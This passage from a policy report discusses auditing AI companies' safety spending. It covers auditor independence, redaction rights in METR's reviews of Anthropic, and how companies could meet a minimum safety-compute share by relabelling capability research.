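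A new law could make the review of spending part of a wider audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers third-party assessment of safety and security practices at leading AI companies. Auditors with enough access to judge those practices could also check project lists and compute logs at little extra cost. They should give separate opinions on spending and on practices, because a company can spend heavily on safety research and still have careless practices.

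### Independence and confidentiality

Who picks the auditor, who pays, and who controls publication all affect how much an audit is worth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's own account of one kind of risk. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is a good sign for this review, but a reader can't know how many reviews a company with a veto has stopped. A spending audit based only on the company's own report could check little beyond the arithmetic.

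The reviewers belong to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The next month, METR made a more thorough assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, for the stated reason that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them.

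The same terms would suit a spending audit, with an absolute ban on vetoes. A single percentage helps competitors much less than research results do. Descriptions of 30 projects help them more than a percentage does, so the auditor might read the full descriptions while the public sees shorter ones. Chan and colleagues suggest showing some sensitive measures only to auditors or key officials. Lifland also considers public disclosure desirable but less essential than verification. That may be true for enforcing a limit, but someone adding up what the field spends can't use a figure that only an auditor has seen.

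*Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on arms control, describes the same trade-off in the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. On-site inspections gave assurance but also opportunities for spying. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments of how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical calculations. A purely technical method can't settle how much an AI company should reveal about its safety budget either, though the stakes are much lower and a compromise should be easier.

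Auditors from the safety field have a conflict of interest. Few people can tell an alignment experiment from a capability experiment, and many of them work for organisations that depend on the same funders and companies they would audit. Requiring auditors to disclose their grants and donated compute would help. So would paying them from a common pool and having someone other than the audited company choose the auditor.

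### When the safety share becomes a target

Auditing gets harder once a company has to reach a minimum safety share. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a legal minimum for safety compute, starting at about 5 percent and rising to perhaps 25. If a company with the invented split had to reach 25 percent, it could reclassify 21 of its 64 percentage points of capability research, say its human-feedback training, as safety. Its safety share would rise from 4 to 25 percent with no change to its experiments.

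A strict definition like Westover and Sheffield's would block the move, but it would also exclude real safety work that improves the product.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research. It would instead require companies to publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that did capability research under the safety label would then bear the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. An auditor could also check that a company has published something more easily than judge the purpose of its research. The starting level of 5 percent is meant to be low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capabilities.

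If a company has to publish its safety experiments, it may not want to use its production code in them, so its researchers might study simpler systems and learn less. The proposal would let researchers ask auditors for exceptions. Requiring publication also doesn't eliminate the benefit to capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes in its own modelling that safety research on 25 percent of a company's compute would speed up capabilities as much as devoting another 5 percent directly to capabilities.

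Compute donated to outside safety non-profits would also count toward the minimum, so an auditor would have to check that it isn't counted again as an in-kind contribution.

An auditor can measure relabelling under any classification rule by applying this year's definitions to last year's jobs. Suppose a company reported a safety share of 4 percent last year and 25 percent this year, but last year's share would have been 23 percent under the new definitions. Then the share grew by 2 points, and the other 19 points of the reported increase came from relabelling. The auditor can only do this if the company kept its old logs, including the code and datasets, so companies would have to start keeping them before any target takes effect.
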